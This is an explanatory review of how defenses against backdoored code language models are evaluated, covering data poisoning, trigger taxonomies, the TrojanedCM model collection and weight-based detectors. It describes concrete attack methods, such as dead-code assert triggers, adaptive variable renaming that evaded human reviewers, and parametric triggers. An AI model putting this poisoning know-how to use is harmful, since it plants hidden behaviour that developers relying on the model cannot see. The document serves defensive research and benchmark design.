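# Evaluating backdoor defenses for code models: benchmarks, metrics and threat-model realism

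## What is a backdoored code model, and what is a defense supposed to achieve?

A code model is a language model that reads or writes source code. Developers use such models to look for bugs, find existing functions, describe what a function does and write new code. A backdoor is a hidden behavior that a model learns in training and that appears only when the input contains a certain pattern, called the trigger. On other inputs, a backdoored model behaves much like an ordinary one, so a developer who tries it on everyday work is unlikely to notice the backdoor. Some researchers write "trojan" instead of "backdoor"; *Trojans in Large Language Models of Code* (Hussain, Rabin and colleagues, 2024) treats the two words as synonyms.

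A defense is any procedure meant to find a backdoor, remove it, or stop it from forming or activating. How to test a defense depends on the task, the kind of model and what the defense returns.

### One poisoned function

*TrojanedCM* (Hussain, Rabin and Alipour, 2023), a public repository of clean and backdoored code models, gives a small example based on a C function in QEMU, an open-source emulator. The function initializes an emulated processor and passes several variables to other functions without checking for buffer overflows, so its label in the training data is "defective". The attacker inserts one line, `assert(-15<=0);`, and changes the label to "non-defective". An assert statement halts a program when its condition is false. This condition is always true, so the line has no effect and the flaw remains.

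The inserted line is the trigger. "Non-defective" is the target output, or payload, which the attacker wants the model to give whenever the trigger is present. Altering training data in this way is called data poisoning, and the altered function is a poisoned sample. The poisoning rate is the fraction of training samples the attacker alters. Hussain and colleagues used rates of 2 to 5%. The dataset here, Devign, has 21,854 training functions, so those rates correspond to about 440 to 1,090 poisoned functions.

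Training adjusts the model's parameters to reduce its average error over all samples. With poisoned data, that average has two parts:

(1/N) × [ Σ over clean samples of loss(f(x), y) + Σ over poisoned samples of loss(f(x + t), y*) ]

Here f is the model, x a piece of code, y its true label, t the trigger and y* the target output. The clean samples train the model to do its ordinary task. The model can reduce its error on the poisoned samples by associating the assert line with "non-defective", whatever the rest of the function contains. Clean samples rarely or never contain the trigger, so they hardly penalize this shortcut, and the model can learn both the task and the shortcut. One CodeBERT model that Hussain and colleagues poisoned with inserted statements of this kind scored 60.5% accuracy on ordinary inputs, against 63.3% for its clean counterpart, but gave the target output on about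 87% of triggered inputs.

Backdoors can differ from this example in several ways. The trigger may be something already in a file, such as a company's name in the copyright notice. The target output may vary with the input. An attacker with access to the finished model can edit its weights without poisoning any data. In clean-label attacks, the attacker adds triggers but leaves every label correct.

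### Tasks and models

*CodeXGLUE* (Lu, Huang and colleagues, 2021) is the benchmark suite that defines the tasks in their standard form. Much of the backdoor research reuses its datasets and splits.

| Task | Input | Output | A target output from the literature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defect detection | One function | "Defective" or "non-defective" | "Non-defective" for a vulnerable function |
| Clone detection | Two functions | Whether both do the same thing | "Not clones" for a matching pair |
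| Code search | A query in plain language | A ranked list of code snippets | A high rank for the attacker's snippet |
| Code summarization | One function | A short description | "Close" where the summary should have "open" |
| Text-to-code generation | A description in plain language | Code | An extra statement that ends the program |
| Completion | An unfinished piece of code | The next tokens or line | An insecure encryption mode |

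These tasks need different metrics. A defect label is right or wrong, so accuracy is enough. Researchers usually score a summary by its word overlap with a reference text, using a metric such as BLEU. Code search returns a ranked list, so an attack changes a snippet's position rather than producing a single wrong answer. *Securing Code Understanding* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026) therefore reports the share of successful attacks for defect detection, summarization and code repair, but the average rank of the triggered snippet for code search, where a lower number means a stronger attack.

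The models fall into three families. Encoders process a whole text at once, interpreting each token (a word or fragment of code) using the tokens on both sides of it. They produce numerical representations rather than text, and researchers train a classifier on those representations. The usual example, *CodeBERT* (2020), has 125 million parameters, and *Analyzing Latent Concepts in Code Language Models* (2025) still treats it as a standard baseline for code understanding. Encoder-decoders such as CodeT5 add a second component that generates output token by token, which suits summarization and translation. The CodeT5 versions in TrojanedCM have between 60 and 770 million parameters.

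Decoder-only models, such as the OpenAI Codex model that powered the first GitHub Copilot, predict each token from the ones before it. Codex's successors do much more than complete lines. *From Code Foundation Models to Agents and Applications* (2025) describes GPT-5-Codex as trained by reinforcement learning on real engineering tasks, with tools and a sandbox for running code. When most developers think of coding assistants, they now think of systems like this.

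The phrase "large language model" can mislead here. *From Tokens To Agents* (2026) notes that since late 2022 it has mainly meant decoder-only models. TrojanedCM's subtitle uses the phrase "large language models of code", although no model in that repository exceeds 770 million parameters. Much of the published evidence on defenses for code comes from encoders and encoder-decoders of about that size.

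### When a defense acts and what it returns

Surveys usually sort defenses by stage. Some act on the data before training, some change the training procedure, and the rest work on a finished model or on the inputs that users give it. (In this literature, a "pre-training defense" is one applied before training starts. The term does not refer to pretraining, the long first phase in which a language model learns from a large general corpus.) The boundaries between stages are not firm. *Security of Language Models for Code* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2024) classifies the spectral method, which looks for statistical outliers among the training samples, as a defense before training. *SoK* (Abad, Krček and colleagues, 2025), a survey of 183 backdoor defenses from all fields of machine learning, classifies the original version of the same method as a defense during training. Both classifications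 are reasonable, because the method cleans data but needs the internal representations of a model that has already been trained on the suspect data.

For evaluation it matters more what the defense returns.

Several defenses return a list of suspect training samples. Activation Clustering groups the samples by the internal activity they cause in a model and marks an unusually small group as poisoned. KillBadCode uses a simple statistical model of which tokens tend to follow which to find tokens whose removal makes the surrounding code more predictable, as deleting a stray assert line might. It then discards the samples that contain them. The usual scores, as in *Semantically-Equivalent Transformations-Based Backdoor Attacks against Neural Code Models* (2025), are the true positive rate, or recall, which is the share of poisoned samples the detector finds, and the false positive rate, which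 is the share of clean samples it marks by mistake.

A defense may instead classify a whole model as clean or backdoored. One method is trigger inversion, in which the defender searches, for each possible output, for a short sequence of tokens that pushes clean inputs to that output. If one output is far easier to reach than the others, the model is suspect. Another method is to examine only the weights, with no training data or test inputs. Hussain and colleagues knew of no such method for code models in 2023, and built their repository because developing one requires many clean and backdoored models to compare. The natural score for a defense that classifies models is its accuracy over a set of clean and backdoored ones.

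Other defenses work on the inputs sent to the model. OSeql removes one line of the input at a time and runs the model on each shortened version. In the QEMU example, deleting the assert line should change the answer from "non-defective" back to "defective", while deleting most other lines should change little, so the outlier reveals the trigger. OSeql returns a flag on an input, together with the suspicious line. CodePurify returns a cleaned input, in which a language model has replaced the suspected trigger. Detection rates are enough to evaluate flags, but evaluating a cleaned input requires checking what the model does with it.

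The remaining defenses produce a model. DeCE changes the loss function during training to keep the model from growing overconfident on any sample, because models tend to learn triggers late in training, as they overfit. EliBadCode takes a trained model, recovers a likely trigger by inversion, and then trains the model further on examples that break the link between that trigger and the target output, a step called unlearning. For both defenses, the evaluator measures how often the trigger still works on the resulting model and how well that model does its ordinary task.

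Because defenses have different goals, the developers of two defenses can both report success, with similar figures, without showing which is better. For example, a detector with 90% recall on the Devign training set at a 5% poisoning rate finds about 984 of 1,093 poisoned functions, but recall doesn't measure whether the remaining 109 can still create a backdoor. If its false positive rate is 10%, the detector also discards about 2,080 clean functions. OSeql instead filters inputs when the model is in use. According to the 2024 review by Chen and colleagues, its developers identified triggers in more than 90% of poisoned inputs across five models. The model itself remains backdoored, and any poisoned input the filter misses still reaches it. Neither figure can be converted into the other without further experiments, and neither is comparable to a drop in attack success after unlearning.

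### What any defense has to show

Any defense must stop the attack, preserve the model's performance on ordinary tasks, and avoid harming a model that was never poisoned.

A defense can easily meet the first demand alone. A defect detector that labels every function "defective" resists the assert trigger perfectly but is useless. Similarly, when Abad and colleagues re-ran published defenses on image classifiers, two of them suppressed a difficult clean-label attack only by reducing ordinary accuracy to single digits. Attack success is still the most commonly reported metric. Roughly 65% of the surveyed papers from AI conferences and 80% of those from security conferences report it, compared with about 48% and 39% for accuracy on clean inputs.

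The requirement about unpoisoned models exists because someone who downloads a model does not know whether it has a backdoor, and many of the models a defense is applied to will have none. Abad and colleagues found that most authors do not discuss what happens when a defense is applied to an unpoisoned model, and recommend that they always report it.

Experiments by Chen and colleagues in 2026 provide some direct evidence for code. They applied five defenses to models they had trained normally on clean data, so there was no backdoor to remove. They judge the loss of ordinary performance to be small, and in most of their results it is; accuracy on defect detection sometimes rose. But some losses were not negligible. Activation Clustering, which discards training samples, cut the share of exactly correct repairs by CodeBERT from 15.2% to 12.8%. Unlearning lowered the search score of UniXcoder,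 another small code model, from 82.6 to 78.0 out of 100.

In the same experiments, Chen and colleagues also found triggers when they ran trigger inversion on these clean models. The triggers were strings that, used as a variable name, pushed the model toward a chosen answer. On defect detection, they changed the answer in 68% of cases for UniXcoder, averaged over the two labels, but in only about 6% for CodeT5. Chen and colleagues call this a natural backdoor and attribute it in part to accidental associations between certain words and labels in the training data. Many of the strings are odd (one is `Token_word_TYPE_Operation_Choice`) and were found by deliberate search, so a programmer would seldom type one by chance. Deliberately planted triggers worked nearly 100% of the time on defect detection, and a detector could use this difference in success rate. But a scanner that flagged every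 model with a working trigger would wrongly flag a clean UniXcoder, and a test set containing only backdoored models would not reveal the error.

A defense can also harm a clean model without lowering its accuracy. After training with DeCE, CodeBERT's accuracy on defect detection rose from 61.3% to 63.7%, but the success rate of the natural triggers also rose, from 37.7% to 47.1%.

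## Which kinds of trigger should a test cover?

The assert line in the QEMU example is only one trigger, and a defense's score can depend heavily on which trigger the evaluator picks. In *Stealthy Backdoor Attack for Code Models*, Yang, Xu and colleagues (2023) applied the spectral method to poisoned training data for code summarization. The method detected about 95% of the samples whose trigger was dead code (an inserted statement that never affects what the program does), but only 1.4% of those whose trigger was a set of renamed variables.

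Le, Le-Cong and colleagues (2025) found the opposite order using a different measure in *Signature in Code Backdoor Detection, how far are we?* They filtered the data with the same method at its usual settings, retrained the model and counted how often the attack still worked. At a 5% poisoning rate, the dead-code triggers still worked on 98 to 100% of triggered inputs, while the renaming trigger never worked. In either study, an evaluator who tested only one trigger could have reported that the defense almost completely succeeded or failed, depending on the trigger.

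The 2024 review by Hussain and colleagues has the most detailed scheme for deciding which triggers to cover. It describes every trigger by its value on each of six aspects.

### The six aspects

A trigger's pipeline stage is the point in training when it enters the model. An attacker can poison the general corpus used for pretraining or the smaller dataset used for fine-tuning, which later adapts the model to one task. An assert line planted in the Devign dataset is a fine-tuning trigger, but the same line in a large pretraining corpus could affect every task the model is later fine-tuned for.

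A trigger's input features are the parts of the input it occupies, such as code or a comment. In an example from Hussain and colleagues, the code fragment `AES.mode_` is a single-feature trigger. If the backdoor also needs the comment "Encrypt the key", the trigger is multi-feature.

Triggers also differ in which samples they target. An attacker puts an untargeted trigger into samples picked at random, and a targeted one only into samples with a certain property, such as a copyright notice that names a fictitious company, HStopPC. A tester whose files never mention HStopPC would see nothing wrong.

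Code context applies only to triggers in code. Hussain and colleagues call a trigger structural if it changes the code's semantics and semantic if it preserves them. They give added statements as an example of a structural trigger and a renamed variable as an example of a semantic one. A later part of this section explains the problems with these definitions.

A trigger's size is the number of tokens it contains. One distinctive variable name is a single-token trigger, and `AES.mode_`, which Hussain and colleagues split into `AES` and `mode_`, is a multi-token one. The tokens must appear in order but need not be adjacent.

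The sixth aspect, the variability of the trigger's content, has more subdivisions than the others.

### Fixed and dynamic content

A fixed trigger, such as `assert(10>5)`, is the same in all poisoned samples or comes from one small shared set. A dynamic trigger changes from sample to sample according to some strategy, and Hussain and colleagues list four such strategies.

Grammar-based triggers go back to *Backdoors in Neural Models of Source Code* (Ramakrishnan and Albarghouthi, 2020). The attacker writes a small set of rules, called a grammar, that generates dead code at random. In the paper's example, each statement combines `if` or `while`, a condition `random() < N` with N between −100 and 0, and one of four messages to print, as in `if random() < -57: print("s3")`. Since `random()` returns a number between 0 and 1, the condition is always false and the message is never printed. If N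 is a whole number, this grammar produces 2 × 101 × 4 = 808 different statements. Ramakrishnan and Albarghouthi expected this variation to make a backdoor harder to install, but found these triggers almost as effective as fixed ones.

A defender cannot rely on deleting dead code before training, because a compiler removes a statement only if it can prove that the statement has no effect. Clang, a widely used C compiler, cannot tell even at its highest optimization level that `sin(x) < -2` is always false. Checking an assertion such as `-15<=0`, however, only requires comparing two constants. A test limited to assertions like that would therefore overstate the effectiveness of any defense that removes dead code.

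A distribution-centric trigger keeps the poisoned sample statistically close to the rest of the data. In one version of CodePoisoner, an attack on several code tasks, a language model generates statements that would fit a gap in the function, and a person picks one. AFRAIDOOR, the attack by Yang and colleagues, renames variables. It uses a small separate model to find names that push each function toward the target output, so `logger` might become `handler` in one function, while another function gets different names. Yang and colleagues asked three people to look for the poisoned samples. The participants found 4.45% of the samples with AFRAIDOOR's triggers, but 100% and 89% of those with the two kinds of dead-code trigger. The study was small, but the gap is wide.

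Yang and colleagues call their triggers adaptive because their content and position depend on the function. Hussain and colleagues use "adaptive" for all dynamic triggers. Le and colleagues distinguish adaptive triggers from grammar-based ones, which is more useful because a grammar generates the trigger statement without regard to the surrounding code. An adaptive trigger also differs from an adaptive attacker, who knows the defense and designs the attack against it.

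A partial trigger is a piece of a larger trigger. If the full trigger is two print statements, the attacker puts both into most of the poisoned samples but only one into the rest, which makes the pattern harder to spot. Hussain and colleagues proposed partial triggers because deleting random statements from the training data had barely affected some code models in earlier experiments. They expect a model could likewise learn a backdoor from incomplete copies of its trigger.

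In a parametric trigger, one token changes at random from sample to sample, and the same token appears in the target output. For example, a comment might contain "apple" in one sample and "river" in another, and the target code in each sample contains the word from its comment. The model learns to copy whatever token is in that position. The attacker can later supply a word that never appeared in the poisoned data, so a defender who searches the training set for a known dangerous output may find nothing. Hussain and colleagues derived this type of trigger from TrojanPuzzle, an attack on code-generation models.

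### What ten attack papers covered

The six aspects first appeared in *A Survey of Trojans in Neural Models of Source Code* (Hussain, Rabin and colleagues, 2023). Unlike the 2024 review, that survey also covered eleven studies of how neural models reach their predictions, most of them about code. Four of the ten papers in its security group dealt with images, prompting or spying on users' text. For the 2024 review, Hussain and colleagues replaced those four with papers on further attacks on code models. They also dropped several definitions, including those of the poisoning rate and the "injection surface", the component the attacker tampers with.

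The new selection changed some conclusions. The number of papers in the chart that used targeted triggers rose from two in 2023 to five in 2024. The earlier survey described semantic triggers as more common in code, while the later review found a roughly even split.

The table below tallies the 2024 chart. A paper can count toward several types within one aspect.

| Aspect | Type | Papers out of ten |
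|---|---|---|
| Pipeline stage | Pretraining | 2 |
| | Fine-tuning | 9 |
| Input features | Single | 8 |
| | Multiple | 2 |
| Target samples | Targeted | 5 |
| | Untargeted | 7 |
| Content | Fixed | 9 |
| | Grammar-based | 5 |
| | Distribution-centric | 3 |
| | Parametric | 1 |
| | Partial | 0 |
| Code context | Structural | 5 |
| | Semantic | 4 |
| | Not applicable (trigger in text) | 3 |
| Size | Single-token | 3 |
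| | Multi-token | 9 |

Some of these counts are higher than they should be, because Hussain and colleagues count a trigger type as used even when a paper includes it only for comparison. For example, AFRAIDOOR has marks for fixed and grammar-based triggers, which Yang and colleagues used only as baselines. One of the two pretraining marks, for CodePoisoner, is also doubtful. The same mark appears in the 2023 chart under ordinary training, probably because the attack's developers trained some small networks from scratch.

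The papers concentrate on a few models, just as they do on a few triggers. Of the ten papers, five use CodeBERT and four use CodeT5 or its successor CodeT5+, with six using at least one of these models. Only three attack a decoder-only model. Hussain and colleagues chose the papers for their date, venue and novelty, so the counts describe what researchers have tried and can't be used to predict what a real attacker would do.

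More recent work uses much the same kinds of trigger. *Data-Efficient Backdoor Attacks on Code Models via Trigger-Neutralized Counterfactual Scoring* (October 2026) uses inserted conditionals and assertions, grammar-generated statements, renamed identifiers and constant unfolding. Constant unfolding replaces a number with a longer expression of equal value, such as `67+(1+2-3)*33` for 67.

Tests of defenses can be even narrower. *CodePurify* (2024) tests its input-cleaning defense, also called CodePurify, against fixed and grammar-based dead code and against CodePoisoner's dead code and renamed identifiers. It leaves out CodePoisoner's language-model-guided trigger because a person has to review each candidate, and constant unfolding because some code contains no constants. Both reasons are practical, but the language-model-guided trigger, which is the most likely to blend in, went untested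 because it was the most laborious to make.

Classifying triggers too coarsely can hide gaps in a test's coverage. *Eliminating Backdoors in Neural Code Models for Secure Code Understanding* (2024), which introduced EliBadCode, divides the common triggers into statements and identifiers. A test with one fixed assertion and one fixed variable name would cover both types but no dynamic triggers.

### Using the aspects as a checklist

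An evaluator can find gaps in a defense test by recording the value of each aspect for every attack in it and looking for trigger types that never appear. This check gives the following result for the three attacks in TrojanedCM.

| Aspect | Dead-code insertion | Variable renaming | Exit token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks | Defect and clone detection | Defect detection | Text-to-code generation |
| Pipeline stage | Fine-tuning | Fine-tuning | Fine-tuning |
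| Input features | Single (code) | Single (code) | Single (text) |
| Target samples | Only defective functions or true clones, otherwise untargeted | Only defective functions, otherwise untargeted | Untargeted |
| Content | Fixed (from a preset list) | Fixed (from a preset list) | Fixed (the word "exit") |
| Code context | Structural | Semantic | Not applicable |
| Size | Multi-token | Single-token | Single-token |

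Under the definition in the 2024 review, the preset lists count as fixed rather than dynamic content because the samples share one set of triggers, even though different samples can receive different statements or names.

The entries for target samples take some judgment. Hussain and colleagues put the dead code and the new variable names only into defective functions. "Untargeted" fits these triggers better, because being defective is the label that the attack is meant to change, not an extra condition like the HStopPC notice. A literal reader could still call them targeted, since being defective is a property of the sample.

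On that reading, seven of the scheme's fifteen types are missing: pretraining, multi-feature, targeted, and all four kinds of dynamic trigger. Some combinations of task and trigger are also missing. The only trigger for code generation is a single English word in the request, and all the triggers placed in code are for classification tasks. If a defense did worse on the text-to-code models, an evaluator could not tell whether the task or the trigger was the cause.

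Filling every gap would be impractical. One type from each aspect gives 2 × 2 × 2 × 5 × 2 × 2 = 160 combinations, before any choice of task or model. A better approach is to start from how the defense works and pick the triggers most likely to defeat it:

- KillBadCode looks for unpredictable tokens, so its test should include distribution-centric triggers, which are built to look ordinary.
- A renamed variable usually appears on several lines, so some copies survive each of OSeql's single-line deletions.
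- Trigger inversion searches for a short sequence of tokens, and might miss a long trigger or one split between code and a comment.
- A filter on the fine-tuning data cannot remove a trigger that the model learned in pretraining.

These predictions are based on the mechanisms, and a defense may do better than they suggest. Only a test that includes the relevant trigger can show whether it does.

### Problems with the scheme

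In their 2024 review, Hussain and colleagues define structural triggers in a way that conflicts with most other work on the subject. They write that dead code changes a program's semantics, whereas Le and colleagues write that fixed, grammar-based and adaptive triggers all preserve the code's functionality and that test cases may therefore fail to expose them.

The disagreement is about the word "semantics". Le and colleagues mean what the program does when it runs, which neither dead code nor a consistently renamed variable changes. Hussain and colleagues must mean something closer to the program's written structure. They trace the distinction to *On the Generalizability of Neural Program Models* (Rabin, Bui and colleagues, 2020), which tested models on programs rewritten without changing their meaning. That study lists both renaming and adding an unused statement as semantics-preserving.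 The difference it records is in the syntax tree, the branching diagram that a parser builds from the code. Renaming changes only the labels at the ends of the branches, while an unused statement adds new nodes.

A defender who took "changes the semantics" literally might wrongly expect ordinary software tests to expose dead-code triggers.

It would be clearer to record separately whether a trigger preserves the program's behavior and whether it preserves the shape of the syntax tree. Constant unfolding preserves behavior but adds nodes, so it is semantic under the written definition but structural according to the examples. Triggers that consist of rewritten code, such as a `for` loop turned into a `while` loop, are hard to classify for the same reason.

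Partial triggers have a different problem, because their definition depends on the outcome of an experiment. Let D be a training set whose poisoned samples all contain the full trigger T, and let D′ be the same set with T cut down to a smaller piece T′ in some samples. Then T′ is a partial trigger if

|ASR(model trained on D) − ASR(model trained on D′)| ≤ ε.

ASR is the attack success rate, the share of triggered inputs that produce the target output. Both models are tested on the same inputs, which contain the full trigger. Hussain and colleagues require the difference in ASR between them to be small but give no value for the threshold ε.

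An evaluator therefore cannot tell from the data alone whether a trigger is partial. They have to train two models first, and the answer may differ between CodeBERT and CodeT5. The 2024 review reports no measured success rates even for its own examples of partial triggers. It would be more practical to call a trigger partial whenever some poisoned samples contain only a piece of it, and to treat the success rate as a finding.

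Two of the aspects also overlap, so two evaluators could fill in the same checklist differently. Hussain and colleagues note that a targeted trigger is also multi-feature, since the company name in effect becomes part of the trigger. Yet their 2024 chart marks three attacks as both targeted and single-feature. One of these is TrojanPuzzle, whose triggers the text of the 2023 survey describes as multi-feature.

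The six aspects also omit some things that affect a test's result, such as the trigger's position. For TrojanedCM's clone-detection models, Hussain and colleagues always put the dead code near the start of the second function because this raised the success rate. In text-to-code generation, they placed the word "exit" and the resulting exit statement either at the beginning or at random positions. For PLBART, another small encoder-decoder, the attack worked on 99% of triggered inputs with the fixed positions and 75% with the random ones.

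The target output is missing as well. Ramakrishnan and Albarghouthi describe a backdoor as a pair of functions, t and r, where t changes the input and r determines how the output should change. The success rate is the probability that

F(t(x)) = r(y),

where F is the model, x an input and y its correct output. The six aspects mostly describe t. Only the parametric type says anything about r, because its changing token has to reappear in the output.

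Ramakrishnan and Albarghouthi distinguish static targets, which are the same for every triggered input, from dynamic ones, which depend on the original output. A dynamic target might be the normal summary with "This method is thread safe" added to the front. The 2024 review defines both kinds in its glossary but leaves them out of the six aspects, so a test can vary the trigger widely and still use a single target. Le and colleagues compared three kinds of trigger, but every attack used the same target, a sentence about loading from the disk safely, so their results cannot show how well the spectral method works when the target is dynamic.

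The poisoning rate also matters. Le and colleagues found that, with the spectral method at its usual settings, the same fixed trigger never worked at a 1% poisoning rate but worked on 98% of triggered inputs at 5%.

Hussain and colleagues define a trigger as something the attacker determines, so their definition excludes the natural backdoors that Chen and colleagues found in clean models. An evaluator could specify all six aspects of a trigger and still not test for natural backdoors.

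## What is in TrojanedCM and other collections of backdoored models, and what can they test?

An evaluator needs many clean and backdoored models to test a detector that uses only a model's weights, but just one or two to test a filter for training data or inputs.

A trained model contains its weights, not a copy of its training data. The weights differ between any two models, even if neither was poisoned. The developer of a detector therefore has to find out how much clean models differ before deciding which differences point to a backdoor.

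TrojAI, a research program on backdoors that began in 2020 under IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community, produced several detectors of this kind. Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026), in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*, describe one that treats all the weights of model i as a single long vector w_i and uses logistic regression to estimate the probability of a backdoor:

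P(backdoor) = 1 / (1 + e^−(a·w_i + b))

The developer fits the vector a and the number b on models already labeled clean or backdoored. For CodeBERT, a has 125 million entries, one per weight. With only a few dozen models to fit, some choice of a and b will almost always separate the two groups perfectly, even if the labels are random. A perfect score on these models is therefore no evidence that the detector works, so the developer needs other labeled models to test it. The TrojAI detector uses only the 1,000 most informative weights, but selecting them also requires labeled models.

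### What TrojanedCM contains

TrojanedCM was the first public attempt to meet this need for code. Hussain and colleagues started from nine pretrained models: CodeBERT, PLBART, three sizes of CodeT5 and four versions of CodeT5+, two of which had extra training on Python. They fine-tuned each model on eight datasets, which gave 72 models, 27 of them clean and 45 backdoored.

| Task | Dataset | Training samples | Versions of the training data | Models |
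|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defect detection | Devign (C/C++) | 21,854 | Clean; dead code; renamed variables | 27 |
| Clone detection | BigCloneBench (Java) | 100,000 | Clean; dead code | 18 |
| Text-to-code generation | CONCODE (Java) | 100,000 | Clean; "exit" at the beginning; "exit" at random positions | 27 |

The next table gives results for five of the nine base models. Accuracies and ASRs are percentages, and the BLEU scores are for generated code.

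| Measure | CodeBERT | PLBART | CodeT5-small | CodeT5-large | CodeT5+ 770M |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Defect detection** | | | | | |
| Accuracy, clean model | 63.3 | 62.2 | 63.0 | 63.5 | 60.8 |
| Accuracy, dead-code model | 60.5 | 62.8 | 63.9 | 62.8 | 61.2 |
| ASR, dead code | 86.8 | 82.0 | 64.2 | 86.8 | 43.6 |
| ASR, renamed variables | 99.1 | 99.3 | 98.1 | 98.8 | 93.3 |
| **Clone detection** | | | | | |
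| Accuracy, clean model | 97.5 | 97.5 | 97.2 | 96.8 | 97.1 |
| ASR, dead code | 100 | 100 | 100 | 99.7 | 100 |
| **Text-to-code generation** | | | | | |
| BLEU, clean model | 30.0 | 23.2 | 24.1 | 24.2 | 25.0 |
| ASR, fixed position | 100 | 99.2 | 100 | 97.6 | 99.9 |
| ASR, random positions | 98.1 | 75.1 | 93.6 | 97.1 | 95.2 |

Ordinary accuracy does not give the backdoors away. Seven of the 18 backdoored defect detectors scored higher than their clean counterparts.

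The backdoors vary in strength, however. On defect detection, the dead-code attack reached an ASR of only 43 to 44% in the two largest CodeT5+ models. Whether that shows a working backdoor depends on how often a clean model would give the same answer. The collection labels a model "backdoored" if it was trained on poisoned data, however it behaves. If a detector passes one of the weak models, the evaluator will count a miss, although the model may have had little backdoor behavior to detect. It would be fairer to report detection rates separately for strong and weak backdoors.

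Hussain and colleagues kept the clone-detection trigger near the start of the second function, which favored strong backdoors. Their tool can also insert the trigger after a random line in either function, but they report no ASR for that setting, so the near-perfect figures apply only to the easier one. The text-to-code results suggest that the difference could be large, since random positions lowered the ASR for all nine base models, by 0.6 to 24 percentage points.

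The other choice was to leave out an attack that put triggers into samples of both classes and reversed every label, so that a triggered defective function became "non-defective" and a triggered sound function became "defective". Hussain and colleagues tried this attack, found drastically lower success rates and dropped it. They don't explain why the rates were lower, but a likely reason is that the model can no longer connect the trigger with one answer and has to work out the correct label and then reverse it. On Devign, a model with 63% accuracy that reversed its answers perfectly would match the attacker's label only 63% of the time. Low accuracy can't be the whole explanation, though, since accuracy on clone detection is about 97%.

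Every classification backdoor in TrojanedCM pushes triggered inputs toward one fixed class. Some detectors are designed to detect exactly this behavior, and the collection cannot be used to test how well they work against attacks without a fixed target.

### The search for a trojan signature

In *On Trojan Signatures in Large Language Models of Code*, Hussain, Rabin and Alipour (2024) used the collection to test one such detector, which Greg Fields and colleagues had proposed in 2021 for image classifiers.

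The detector looks only at a classifier's last layer, which computes a score for each class c from the model's internal representation h of the input:

s_c = Σ_j W_cj h_j + b_c

The model outputs the class with the highest score. For a backdoor with a fixed target, the target class must score highest on any input that contains the trigger. If the entries of h are never negative, larger weights in the target's row of W raise its score for every input. Fields and colleagues found this pattern in backdoored image models, where the distribution of the target class's weights was shifted to the right of the other classes' distributions. They called this shift a trojan signature.

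To look for the same shift in code models, Hussain and colleagues took the weights for the two classes and drew a smoothed curve for each, using Gaussian kernel density estimation:

f(x) = (1/nh) Σ_i K((x − x_i)/h)

Here x_i are the n weights in a row, K is the normal bell curve, and h is now the smoothing width. The formula places a small bell curve on each weight and adds the curves together.

They first examined the TrojanedCM models, in which fine-tuning had changed all the weights. These were nine defect detectors with the dead-code backdoor, nine with the renaming backdoor and nine clone detectors with the dead-code backdoor, and none of them showed the shift.

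In the second setting, they froze the pretrained weights of four of the base models and trained only the classifier layer on defect detection, so that the effect of the poisoning would have to appear there. Again there was no major shift. Accuracy dropped to between 54 and 57%. The lack of a signature means little for the dead-code backdoor, which mostly failed, with ASRs of 10 to 25%. The renaming backdoor is a better test because its ASRs were 61 to 74%, although a classifier this inaccurate will call many defective functions safe without any trigger.

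Hussain and colleagues offer two explanations. Code models are much larger than the image models that Fields and colleagues studied, so the backdoor's effect may be spread over more weights. Code triggers may also be subtler than image triggers such as color filters, and may require smaller changes to the weights.

Some of the TrojAI results support the first explanation. For a fixed dataset and type of trigger, one team's weight-based detector became less accurate as the models grew, though Reese and colleagues warn that model architecture and the number of training examples could also affect this trend. The first explanation is harder to apply to the frozen models, where only the last layer could change. The backdoor could not spread to other layers, yet the shift was still missing.

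Hussain and colleagues do not discuss another possible explanation. Reese and colleagues note that the signature appears when the final representation has no negative values, as in most common image networks. Transformers usually end with a normalization step that leaves both positive and negative values, so a larger weight can lower a class's score as easily as raise it, and there is no clear reason to expect a shift to the right.

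The study also used little of what the collection offers. Hussain and colleagues plotted only backdoored models and judged the curves by eye. With two classes, one row will nearly always have a somewhat higher average than the other, so a small shift can't be interpreted without comparing it with the shift in clean models, which TrojanedCM includes.

Hussain and colleagues conclude that detecting backdoors in code models from weights alone is hard, but they tested only one pattern in one layer. In a TrojAI round on question answering, two detectors that used statistics or selected weights from the whole network reached AUCs of 0.95 and 0.97. The AUC is the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen backdoored model a higher score than a randomly chosen clean one, so guessing scores 0.5. Those detectors had 120 labeled models for training, whereas TrojanedCM has nine backdoored models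 and nine clean ones for any one attack.

The two papers also describe the clone detectors' labels in opposite ways, so anyone who reuses these models should check the labels. In the 2023 paper, class 1 means "clone", and the attack makes matching pairs look like non-clones. In the 2024 paper, class 0 means "clone", and the attack makes non-matching pairs look like clones. Both papers give class 0 as the target, so the plots are unaffected. The 2023 description fits that paper's worked example, in which the label for two Java hashing functions changes from "clones" to "non-clones".

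The mix-up could ruin a measurement of ASR. Suppose the 2023 description is right, but an evaluator follows the 2024 one, adds triggers to non-matching pairs, and counts every class 0 ("non-clone") answer as a success. A clean model will then seem to have a backdoor with an ASR close to 100%, because class 0 is the correct answer for those pairs.

### How much nine clean models can show

Suppose a new detector correctly passes all nine clean models for one task. If its true false-alarm rate is p, and the models are independent, the chance of this happening is (1 − p)^9. The 95% upper bound on p is the value at which that chance falls to 5%. For n clean models,

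p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

With n = 9, the bound is about 28%, so a detector that wrongly flags more than a quarter of all clean models could still get a perfect score. With all 27 clean models, the bound is about 10.5%. The same arithmetic applies to missed backdoors, so a detector that finds all nine models with a given backdoor might have a true detection rate as low as 72%.

A false-alarm rate of 10% would be a serious problem in practice. If 10 of 1,000 downloaded models had a backdoor, a detector with this rate would flag 99 clean models and at most 10 backdoored ones.

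Even these bounds are optimistic, because the models are not independent. Seven of the nine base models belong to the CodeT5 family. Combining the tasks counts each base model three times and assumes that the false-alarm rate is the same for every task. Any model used to develop the detector or set its threshold also cannot be used to test it fairly.

An evaluator would need 59 clean models with no false alarms to bring the bound down to 5%, and 299 to bring it down to 1%. Using 59 is feasible for models of this size. Hussain and colleagues spent somewhat more than 200 GPU hours on all 72 models, or roughly three hours each, so 59 clean models would take about 180 GPU hours.

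### What a detector may learn instead of the backdoor

More models help test a detector only if the backdoor is the sole difference between the clean and backdoored ones. Models in a collection usually share a training recipe, and a detector can respond to traces of that recipe instead of the backdoor.

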